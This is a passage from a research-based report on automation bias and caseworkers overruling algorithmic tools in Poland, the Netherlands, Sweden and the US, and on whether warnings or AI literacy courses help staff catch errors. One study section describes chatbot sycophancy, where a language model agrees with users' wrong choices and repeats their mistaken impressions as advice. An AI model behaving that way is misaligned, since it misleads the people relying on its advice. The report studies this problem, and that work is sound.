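The overrule rate also misses much of the influence that clerks had. They entered most of the answers themselves, and a different answer could produce a different profile. In the fictional example, a clerk who has read the doctor's letter might select an obstacle to work other than "health". If the software then put the woman in profile II, he would have nothing to overrule, and the statistics would count the case as agreement with the tool.

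Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how clerks dealt with answers that didn't fit the lists. The question about obstacles to work had 22 possible answers, but neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. Some clerks chose the closest answer. One recorded "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem seemed to be lacking an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" when the problem was personal hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a listed obstacle, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the software calculated.

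Clerks also had to interpret conditional answers. A jobseeker might be willing to commute three hours a day, but only for a good salary. The list had no room for the condition, so the clerk had to decide whether the jobseeker counted as willing to commute. Some clerks explained the questions in their own words, and some skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. For example, a clerk might assume that a man who had turned down several job offers did not want to work, although he might have had good reasons and his situation might have changed since. The jobseeker could not correct such an assumption because he didn't see which answer the clerk had chosen.

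A clerk could use the answers to correct an error in a profile, but he could also introduce one. Sending every homeless person to profile III took away most of the help available to them. Niklas found that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker expected, which might not be what she needed. To find out how often this happens, an agency would have to check the recorded answers against the interviews, for example by having a second clerk re-interview a sample of people.

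### How the tool ended

Poland's data protection authority and civil society groups criticised the tool before its launch. The Supreme Audit Office later reviewed the employment service and found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. According to AlgorithmWatch, the scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III.

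The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled unanimously against the tool in 2018 on formal grounds. The government had specified in a regulation which personal data the tool could use, but parliament should have done so in a statute. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The ruling did not depend on how often clerks corrected the software, so the tool's abolition is weak evidence of whether their oversight worked.

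### Three Dutch experiments on following a score

Polish clerks worked under time pressure and knew that the system recorded their changes. In the experiments on teachers' contracts that Kazim and Tomlinson describe, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022, *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*) tested how people treat a score when they can reject it freely.

Participants imagined sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. Half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the predictions were 95 per cent accurate.

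The researchers made the scores and evaluations conflict. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a positive or mixed evaluation, and one of the other two teachers had the negative one. Participants who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher therefore followed the score despite the evaluation. If people defer to algorithms in particular, more participants should do this when the score comes from an algorithm.

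| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens treated the two kinds of score almost alike. The small difference in the first two experiments combined could easily be due to chance, although the data don't rule out a modest effect. The odds of following the score could have been anywhere from 23 per cent lower to 48 per cent higher with the algorithm. The civil servants were less likely to follow a score from the algorithm than one from the consultants, and this difference was statistically significant.

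The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This analysis included only participants of Dutch descent. Among the citizens, 12.3 per cent followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. Among the civil servants, 5.0 per cent followed it when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.3 per cent when she had a Dutch one.

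The evidence for selective adherence is fairly weak. The difference among citizens is significant at the 5 per cent level only on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. The researchers had registered that prediction in advance, but a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.083. Most of the difference also came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share following the low score rose from 6.2 per cent with a Dutch name to 12.9 per cent with the Moroccan one. Among participants who thought that an algorithm had produced it, the share rose from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between these two increases and acknowledge that their sample was too small to test this well. The experiment gives some evidence that people apply advice selectively, but no evidence that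 algorithms make this worse.

The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that took nationality into account and wrongly accused many families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made participants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. To support this, they report no significant difference between the algorithm and the consultants among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. They also think participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, since the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations or show how long any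 effect of the scandal lasted.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general tendency towards automation bias, but they warn that officials may still come to defer too readily to AI. They suggest that deference could grow with experience of tools that usually work well, as it may have among pilots. Participants in their experiments each made a single decision with an unfamiliar tool.

Their test was also narrower than the question an agency has to answer. It compared algorithms only with human experts, and it showed participants the conflicting evaluation next to the score, whereas the job-centre clerk has to search for the letter. The experiment also had no known right answer. Participants had read that the score was 95 per cent accurate, so some of those who rejected it may have shown algorithm aversion. The large majority rejected it, which shows that people are willing to overrule a score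 when the contrary evidence is in front of them and they lose nothing by doing so, but not that they are good at recognising errors.

### What a low overrule rate leaves open

A low overrule rate can be consistent with either excellent or very poor oversight. The clerks changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, which could have corrected nearly all the errors of a tool that was wrong in 0.6 per cent of cases, but at most 5.8 per cent of the errors of a tool that was wrong in 10 per cent.

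The Polish tool was probably not accurate enough to explain why clerks so rarely overruled it. The audit office had found that it could discriminate, most job centres wanted it changed, and a planned new split was enough to affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed. But nobody has measured how many profiles were wrong under the statute, so the share of errors that clerks caught is unknown.

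Automation bias may still have played a part, even though many clerks disliked the tool. Skitka's students underestimated the reliability of their automated aid, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. A clerk can also think poorly of the software in general and fail to question it in a particular case, especially in a four-minute interview. Another clerk may notice an error but accept the profile because he fears a supervisor's questions. The jobseeker suffers the same harm, but a course on spotting errors would not help this clerk, because he has already spotted it.

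An agency can use seeded cases to find out which of these problems it has. If clerks overrule more often when they know no supervisor will see their decisions, fear is probably holding them back. If they catch more errors when they have twice as long for each file, they need more time. If neither change makes much difference, they are probably not noticing the errors, and training or a different screen may help.

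The same questions apply to overrule rates for other public tools, such as VioGén and RisCanvi. Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk of further violence by a partner or former partner, and Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. A low overrule rate for either tool would be hard to interpret without knowing the tool's error rate and how staff learned to use it.

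Neither the Polish research nor the Dutch experiments compared trained with untrained staff. The Polish clerks had some instruction from a handbook, so their low overrule rate doesn't show that a lack of training was the cause. The Polish case does show that caseworkers can have an overrule right, a button for it and written guidance, and still almost never overrule.

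## What happens when caseworkers do overrule

Polish clerks changed too few profiles for anyone to judge whether they changed the right ones. Staff elsewhere have overruled their tools far more often, so researchers could compare their decisions with what the tool alone would have produced, or with decisions made without it. Some of these staff improved on the tool and others did worse.

### Allegheny County's hotline

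The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, takes calls about possible abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" each report for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that condenses the family's records into a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that the county will place a child outside the home, and another the chance that someone will report the child again. The screen shows the highest score for any child in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the report also gets a "mandatory" flag. The call worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

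When the tool looked up family history, some database queries returned zero instead of the real number, so many scores came out too low. This fault made the tool useful to researchers. In a later paper on the same hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months in which staff saw a score and had a choice. The score was too low in just over half of them and too high in about a quarter, though usually not by much. Of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the flag, 1,958 did not.

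Call workers took the tool into account. They screened in 77 per cent of the reports that met the threshold for the flag, compared with 65 per cent before the tool existed. Among all other reports, the share screened in fell from 61 to 49 per cent.

Call workers did not follow the scores blindly. In the original study, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15. Staff screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15 per cent in the second. Call workers had picked out families with greater problems, even though the displayed scores did not distinguish them. They also avoided many omission errors, screening in reports that should have carried the flag at much the same rate whatever score was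 displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence on commission errors is less reassuring. Staff screened in 66 per cent of the reports that displayed the flag, so a call worker and a supervisor overruled the tool in about a third of them. Staff screened in 57 per cent of the reports that displayed the flag by mistake. According to the original study, this difference suggests that staff can recognise a mistaken flag even when they need a supervisor's approval to overrule it. However, there were only 41 such reports according to the later paper, so the 57 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points and the difference could easily be due to chance.

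The later paper also compares similar reports, accounting for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. In this comparison, a mistaken flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and the investigations that followed led to services less often. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias, although these estimates are uncertain too. The approval rule may have contributed, because it makes closing a flagged report more work.

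In a 2012 study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, Bushway, Owens and Piehl found the opposite pattern among judges in Maryland. When a recommendation for a violent offence was too low, judges tended to give a lighter sentence, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high. Hotline workers may worry most about leaving a child in danger, while judges may worry most about punishing someone too harshly. An agency should test its staff with errors in both directions, because people who catch one kind may miss the other.

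Neither Allegheny paper describes how the county trained call workers to use the tool. Both point out that staff still had the caller's account and the family's records, which contained the correct history even when the score left it out. Many call workers had also learned to judge these records before the tool existed, so they knew how to do the job without it.

The results don't show that staff would catch a wrong score when nothing else in the case points to danger. The fault did not affect reports at random, so staff may have screened in the underestimated families because of what the caller said, without noticing anything odd about the score. That protects the child just as well as noticing the error would. The papers also can't give a correct-overrule rate or a wrong-overrule rate, because even a correct score is only a prediction, so a score that was too low is not quite the same as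 a wrong recommendation.

Staff discretion also kept the gap between racial groups smaller than the tool alone would have produced. If the county had simply investigated the highest-scoring reports, it would have screened in 66 per cent of those involving Black children and 51 per cent of the others, a gap of 15 points. The actual shares were 62 and 53 per cent, and this nine-point gap was the same as before the tool existed.

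### The Swedish employment service

Sweden's employment service uses a tool that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months without help. It recommends that she search on her own, get job-search assistance from a private provider, or receive intensive support such as vocational training or a language course. A caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it, talks to the jobseeker in a remote meeting, and decides. Rambjer analysed 130,705 of these decisions, which 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022.

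The service strongly advised caseworkers to follow the tool when it recommended job-search assistance, and they had to record a reason if they didn't. They needed a committee's approval to move someone into job-search assistance against the tool's advice. Otherwise they could decide freely. They could also correct the information in the tool and run it again. Rambjer describes these rules and refers to internal guidance, but mentions no training in recognising when the tool is wrong.

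Caseworkers overruled the tool in 13.5 per cent of cases, counting only the choice between searching alone and any kind of programme. When the tool recommended searching alone, they put 9.3 per cent of people in a programme instead. When it recommended a programme, they let 53.7 per cent search alone. Because the tool recommended searching alone for about nine people in ten, most overrules still put people in a programme, roughly 11,000 against 6,500 that let them search alone.

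Rambjer judged these decisions by the share of people left to search alone who found full-time work within six months. That share should be high if caseworkers can tell who needs no help. Because of the selective-labels problem, Rambjer could only estimate what the share would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people. The caseworkers' share was 1.3 percentage points lower than the tool's estimated share, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers beat the tool.

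The tool did only 1.8 points better than choosing people at random. Caseworkers did 0.5 points better than random, so their overrules lost more than two-thirds of the tool's small advantage. The service had already weakened the tool by varying its cut-off by how long a person had been out of work, which lost about another point.

Overruling did not raise employment overall either. Rambjer compared caseworkers who often overrule the tool with those who seldom do. Rambjer estimates that a caseworker with the average overrule rate lowers the share of people in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with one who always follows the tool. By twelve months, the estimated effect is smaller and could be due to chance. Part of the early loss might arise because people on a course have less time to look for jobs, but Rambjer attributes most of it to which people caseworkers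 chose for programmes, rather than how many.

The reasons that caseworkers recorded help to explain these results. The table covers people whom the caseworker let search alone even though the tool recommended job-search assistance. It compares them with a baseline of 55.6 per cent, the share of jobseekers who would find full-time work within six months if they all searched alone.

| Reason the caseworker gave | Jobseekers | Share who found full-time work |
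|---|---|---|
| Already had some work or would soon start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points above average |
| Had a high chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points above average |
| Already had help from a body that employers and unions fund | 295 | 16.5 points below average |
| Sat on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points below average |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32 points below average |

A job that starts next month is useful information that the tool lacked, whereas a judgement that someone has good chances is a forecast. Caseworkers who gave such a forecast as their reason were right more often than chance would predict, but only 47 did so, and they may not be typical.

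The service's guidelines also listed grounds for keeping someone out of a programme if they were about to start a job, were getting help from another body or sat on a company's board. A caseworker who overruled the tool for one of these reasons was applying a guideline that the tool did not contain. Counting this as poor judgement would be unfair, even when the person kept out then failed to find work.

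People who declined the programme had the worst results. The service allows caseworkers to assign people to a programme against their wishes, but many caseworkers evidently let them decline. Few of those who declined managed without the programme, though the figures don't prove that it would have helped them.

Caseworkers also placed immigrants and people born in Sweden in programmes at more similar rates than the tool recommended. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of the Swedish-born, a wider gap than Rambjer thinks their job prospects justified. Caseworkers placed 15.3 per cent and 12.7 per cent. But their overrules lowered employment among the Swedish-born and made no clear difference for immigrants. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the service values equal access compared with jobs.

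Rambjer describes an earlier Swiss pilot in which Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2006) gave a randomly chosen group of caseworkers a statistical tool for matching jobseekers to programmes. The caseworkers seldom followed its recommendations, and their clients' employment did not differ significantly from that of other jobseekers. The pilot therefore couldn't establish whether the recommendations were any good. Rambjer doesn't say what training the caseworkers had.

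### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool similar to Allegheny's in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet there on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. One member reads out the account of the call, others look up records and write shared notes, and the team discusses the case until everyone agrees. For 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly assigned households to two groups, and the teams could see the scores for only one. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

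The score again runs from 1 to 20. It reflects the chance that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. The tool calculates it mainly from the household's past contact with child protection and doesn't use the new allegation.

Before the trial, the county used worked examples to teach its staff about this gap. If a child has no history with the service but a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation, whatever the score. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but the county should not investigate if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect. When the trial ended, supervisors still correctly recalled that the score only summarised history. Grimon and Mills mention no error-exposure training.

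Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require them to. Teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills then tracked the children in statewide hospital records. Children in the group with visible scores had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This estimate is uncertain. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7 per cent of the time, and the data are compatible with anything from a 43 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise.

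The evidence is somewhat stronger for an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on it than other children. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. All six improved, so a real benefit is likely, but its size is unclear.

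The teams achieved this without focusing their investigations on the children with the highest scores. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the tool, and in both cases a child's chance of an investigation hardly depended on the score. A manager who measured only agreement with the tool would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

Yet the tool changed which children teams chose to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had access to the tool, and in 6 per cent when it did not. When teams had the tool, the children they decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits later, although this difference is only marginally significant. This suggests that teams with the tool were better at recognising which children were safe.

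Grimon and Mills looked in the teams' notes for an explanation. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Each increase was about four percentage points. They suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's past and let them focus more on what had changed. The benefit came almost entirely from difficult cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

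The tool might also have helped simply by reminding teams to think about family history, and the trial can't rule this out. But for 11 per cent of the children in the group with access, teams tried to look up the score but it was temporarily unavailable. These children did no better than the control group, which is some evidence that the score itself mattered.

### What separates helpful from harmful overruling

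Staff overruled well when they had relevant information that the tool lacked. The Colorado teams could read the new allegation and knew that the tool could not use it. A Swedish caseworker who hears that a jobseeker starts work next month has equally decisive information. But caseworkers also learn plenty in meetings that doesn't improve the decision, such as how strongly someone dislikes the idea of a course. Before overruling, a caseworker should be able to name the fact that the tool lacks and explain why it changes the answer, as the job-centre clerk with the doctor's letter easily could.

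Experience from before the tool arrived may also help, but the evidence is thin. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether call workers who started after the tool arrived would correct its scores as well as those who started earlier. If not, they suggest, new staff may need training in how to use the other sources of data. In Sweden, the caseworkers who beat the tool had no more experience and no higher pay than the others, though they did overrule it less often. This doesn't settle the question, because years of service are not quite the same as practice in judging cases unaided. An agency can test whether earlier experience helps by giving the same seeded cases to staff who joined before and after the tool arrived.

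Staff may also overrule because they have a goal that differs from what the tool predicts. Rambjer sets this out in a simple model. Let y be a jobseeker's chance of finding work alone and g the amount by which a programme would raise that chance. The value of giving her a place is

α(1 − y) + (1 − α)g

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the service puts on helping those most in need, and the rest of the weight goes to raising employment. The Swedish tool estimates only y.

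Suppose the programme has one place left and two jobseekers could take it. The first has a 20 per cent chance of finding work alone, and the programme would raise it by 2 percentage points. The second has a 50 per cent chance, and the programme would raise it by 15 points. The tool recommends giving the place to the first. A caseworker who gives it to the second does worse on Rambjer's targeting measure, because she leaves the jobseeker with the lower chance to search alone. But she raises expected employment by 13 points more than if she had followed the recommendation. With these numbers, she is right only if α is below about 0.3.

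Employment fell over six months, but it would have risen if Swedish caseworkers had been making this trade successfully. Rambjer therefore suggests that they may have tried to pick the people who would benefit most and chosen badly. Some programmes may also take longer than a year to help participants, and the data do not cover a long enough period to check.

The Colorado teams may have made a similar trade-off more successfully. The county had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. Grimon and Mills think the teams looked for children whom a visit would help, and estimate that they did better than if they had simply investigated the children with the highest scores. A social worker can see from the records that a colleague visited last month, whereas a caseworker will find it much harder to tell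 from one conversation how much a course will help someone.

People can also use their discretion for purposes that no agency would defend. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Albright, which found that judges in Kentucky bail cases overruled low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. An agency that reviews overrules should therefore break them down by group as well as by reason.

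### Whether staff overrule without training

Staff sometimes overrule a tool without having been trained to do so. Swedish caseworkers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations for a programme, and Rambjer describes no course that taught them when to do this. Although they had to give a reason, they also recorded 3,161 departures from recommendations of job-search assistance. Polish clerks also had to justify each change, but they overruled in under 1 per cent of cases by most counts. The justification requirement alone therefore can't explain the low Polish figure.

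None of these studies compared trained with untrained staff using the same tool, so they don't show that training is unnecessary. In the two American counties, where discretion worked fairly well, staff had either learned to judge cases before the tool existed or received instruction in what the score left out. In Sweden, caseworkers overruled the tool often, but on average this didn't improve decisions. This fits the idea that preparation makes overruling better rather than more frequent. But it is weak evidence, because the agencies also differed in their tasks and the quality of their tools, and the Colorado workers decided in teams.

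Where staff already overrule freely, a course should teach them which reasons for overruling tend to prove right, not just urge them to be more critical of the tool. The agency can find this out by recording the reason for every overrule and later checking what happened to the people concerned. Based on the Swedish figures, caseworkers would learn to trust a confirmed job offer and to be cautious about leaving someone with poor prospects to search for work alone because she would rather not take part.

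## Warnings, awareness sessions and AI literacy courses

The cheapest way to prepare caseworkers to overrule a tool is to tell them it can be wrong. An agency can do this with a line on the screen, a short briefing or a longer course on artificial intelligence. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But one experiment they cite found that instructions can reduce one kind of error, even if they don't prevent it.

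### Brief warnings

Skitka describes this experiment in the same NASA report as the flying task with the automated aid. This time 144 students did the task, alone or in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. As before, the experimenters told all the students, including the comparison group, that the aid could err.

The students received one of three versions of the instructions.

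| What the experimenters told the students | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| They must check every directive, because people tend to rely too much on such aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Students who heard the third version followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives, compared with 64 per cent in the first group. This is a useful improvement for a few minutes' work, but the students still made many errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal article on the experiment, also reports that training about the bias reduced commission errors.

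Skitka concludes that explaining the errors worked and that an order to check did not. The evidence for this distinction is weaker than the evidence that the third version helped. Only 32 crews (one student or a pair) received each version, and their scores varied widely. Judging by the reported averages and spreads, the difference between the first and third versions is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the second and third could be due to chance, although Skitka reports it as significant.

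Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, but this made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. In a companion experiment, professional pilots who flew in pairs also showed automation bias.

None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whichever version they had heard. This is probably because a directive gives people something to check at a particular moment, whereas they can only notice an unannounced event if they keep watching the gauges. Similarly, caseworkers can check a recommendation when it appears, but a general warning doesn't tell them which unmarked files to reopen. An agency worried about omission errors could have staff review a random sample of those files.

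The experiment tested short instructions given just before the task, so it can't show what a longer course would achieve or whether the effect would last. Checking was also easy, because the gauges were on the same screen. A caseworker who has to find and read a letter may be less likely to follow the same instruction, although she doesn't have to steer with a joystick while doing so. Skitka's results for this experiment don't include how the students responded to correct directives. The third version may have made them reject more of those too.

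### Longer courses

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 with physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They reported the results in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

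The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could use ordinary medical resources and, if they wished, read advice from the language model ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three patients. Three physicians who didn't know which advice each participant had received then marked the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

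| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages. The averages also include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice, so the effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than those gaps. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the physicians who received altered advice still made the right first-choice diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors.

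Part of the difference may reflect a lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a patient anyway loses nothing by following a wrong recommendation, but will still score worse than a colleague who received the right answer. The trial had no group without AI. The comparison group received the model's unaltered advice, although Qazi describes it as unassisted in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, a summary of a talk.

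The trial had no untrained group either, so it shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training, but not that the training had no effect. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented nearly half of the loss. If they would have lost 14 points, the course made no difference. If they would have lost only 8, it made physicians more vulnerable, perhaps by teaching them how useful AI can be. To find out, researchers would need to compare the loss from planted errors in trained and untrained physicians, which requires four groups: trained and untrained, each with and without the errors.

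The same team's earlier trial doesn't fill this gap. Qazi's summary credits AI literacy training with improving diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. But according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 participants took the training before the researchers randomly chose which of them could use a language model as well as conventional resources. The gain therefore measures how much access to the model helped trained physicians, and untrained physicians might have gained just as much. LUMS notes that Pakistan has too few specialists and its physicians have many patients, so good advice may help more there than in a well-staffed hospital.

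Welfare caseworkers work under different conditions from these physicians. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than twice as long as the average profiling interview in Poland, and years of medical education to help them recognise a bad diagnosis. The advice was also wrong in half of one group's cases, which may have put those physicians on their guard, whereas caseworkers with a tool that is usually right may get fewer reminders that it can fail. Lessons on writing prompts are also of little use to caseworkers whose software only produces a score.

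Another experiment did compare two courses, but they covered a different weakness of AI: sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations. Participants first made their own ranking, then discussed it with the language model GPT-4o and gave a final answer. They did two tasks before the training and two after.

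All participants watched a video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The other group learned more about sycophancy and was given five specific strategies, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking the model for criticism and evidence. This second group did not practise making decisions.

The special course taught participants to get somewhat more independent advice, but it didn't significantly improve their final rankings compared with the general course. The model was just as likely to repeat participants' wrong choices, but less likely to put them in exactly the same positions as the participant had. The odds of such an exact match were about three-quarters lower than with the general course, although this estimate is imprecise. Since both groups watched the awareness video, the experiment can't show whether the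 video helped.

These results matter mainly for offices where staff discuss cases with a chatbot. If a clerk types that a jobseeker seems unwilling to work, the chatbot may repeat that impression as advice, even if it is mistaken. A scoring tool doesn't adapt to the clerk's opinion unless she enters it as one of the answers.

### People who already know more about AI

If general knowledge of AI protects people against its mistakes, people who know more about AI should follow its wrong advice less often. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets receive military training and some instruction in AI, and they scored higher on a short test of AI knowledge.

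Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues separately analysed the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Across all these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

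The comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of selection. West Point chooses its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Those who did identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is little better than guessing between two answers. The public also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but it can't adjust for everything that distinguishes someone who chooses a military career and wins a place at the academy. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused the difference.

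Their analysis also offers little evidence that general AI knowledge protected the cadets from following wrong advice. Once the analysis controlled for whether someone was a cadet, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were not clearly less likely to follow wrong advice. Something else may have protected the cadets, such as their skill at the task or a general reluctance to change their minds. They changed their answers less often than the public even when the advice came from a human.

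Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, in 44 to 45 per cent of rounds. But the number of rounds in the analysis suggests that this figure includes people who already had the right answer and kept it. It is therefore a poor measure of whether either group distrusted good advice, and weak evidence that the cadets' caution did not make them reject more of it.

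The cadets did pay attention to how thoroughly the source of the advice had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the source had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. In this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it couldn't improve anyone's answers. The same habit could be useful in an office where test results reflect how a tool performs.

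Knowledge of AI is also difficult to measure by asking people how much they know. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, studied 410 human resources managers in Germany, whose work resembles casework because they assess applicants. They rated their own AI literacy and then looked at a screen on which a tool ranked job applicants. They judged how helpful and trustworthy the screen was and answered five factual questions about what it showed. They then did the same with a version that explained the ranking in one of three ways.

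Managers who rated their AI literacy as moderate or high found the screens with explanations more helpful, but the explanations did not generally improve their understanding. Only one type, which showed the factors behind the ranking, helped the managers with the highest self-ratings. Their average rose from 2.0 to 3.4 correct answers out of five, but this group started with unusually low scores, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. Among managers with low self-rated literacy, the average fell from 2.9 to 2.4 when explanations showed how a different application would have changed the result.

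The managers received no course, so the study doesn't show what AI literacy training would do. It does suggest that an agency shouldn't judge a course by asking participants whether they feel more competent. Factual questions about the tool better test what they have learned, and seeded cases better test whether they can use it.

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned caseworkers or other civil servants to a warning or an AI literacy course and then measured how well they caught a tool's errors. An agency therefore has to run its own trial or infer from studies of students, physicians and cadets what a course might do for its staff.

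### Why knowing about the bias may not be enough

A clerk can accept that software makes mistakes and still not know that the file in front of him contains one. The students in Skitka's first experiment already doubted the aid, so telling them again that it was fallible would have added little. In the fictional job centre, a clerk who had been given a general warning would still miss the doctor's letter unless he decided to open every document in every file.

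Few offices have time to check every file. In a Polish job centre that processed at least 60 people a day, one extra minute per person would have taken at least an hour. Staff therefore have to choose which files to examine, and a general warning doesn't help them choose. The word "Verify" had the same weakness, because it appeared next to both correct and incorrect directives.

A general warning can also reduce trust in good recommendations. Suppose each recommendation raises some doubt in the caseworker, and she overrules the tool when her doubt passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but many correct ones raise just as much. A warning that only makes her more suspicious in general lowers her threshold, so she catches more errors but also rejects more correct recommendations. Specific information about the tool can instead increase her doubt about wrong recommendations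 without affecting her doubt about correct ones.

The table gives a hypothetical example with 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The example assumes that doubt follows a bell curve for both right and wrong recommendations, and that overruling a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision.

| | Wrong recommendations overruled (of 100) | Right recommendations overruled (of 900) | Wrong decisions (of 1,000) |
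|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 7 | 6 | 99 |
| General warning | 31 | 60 | 129 |
| Specific information | 31 | 6 | 75 |

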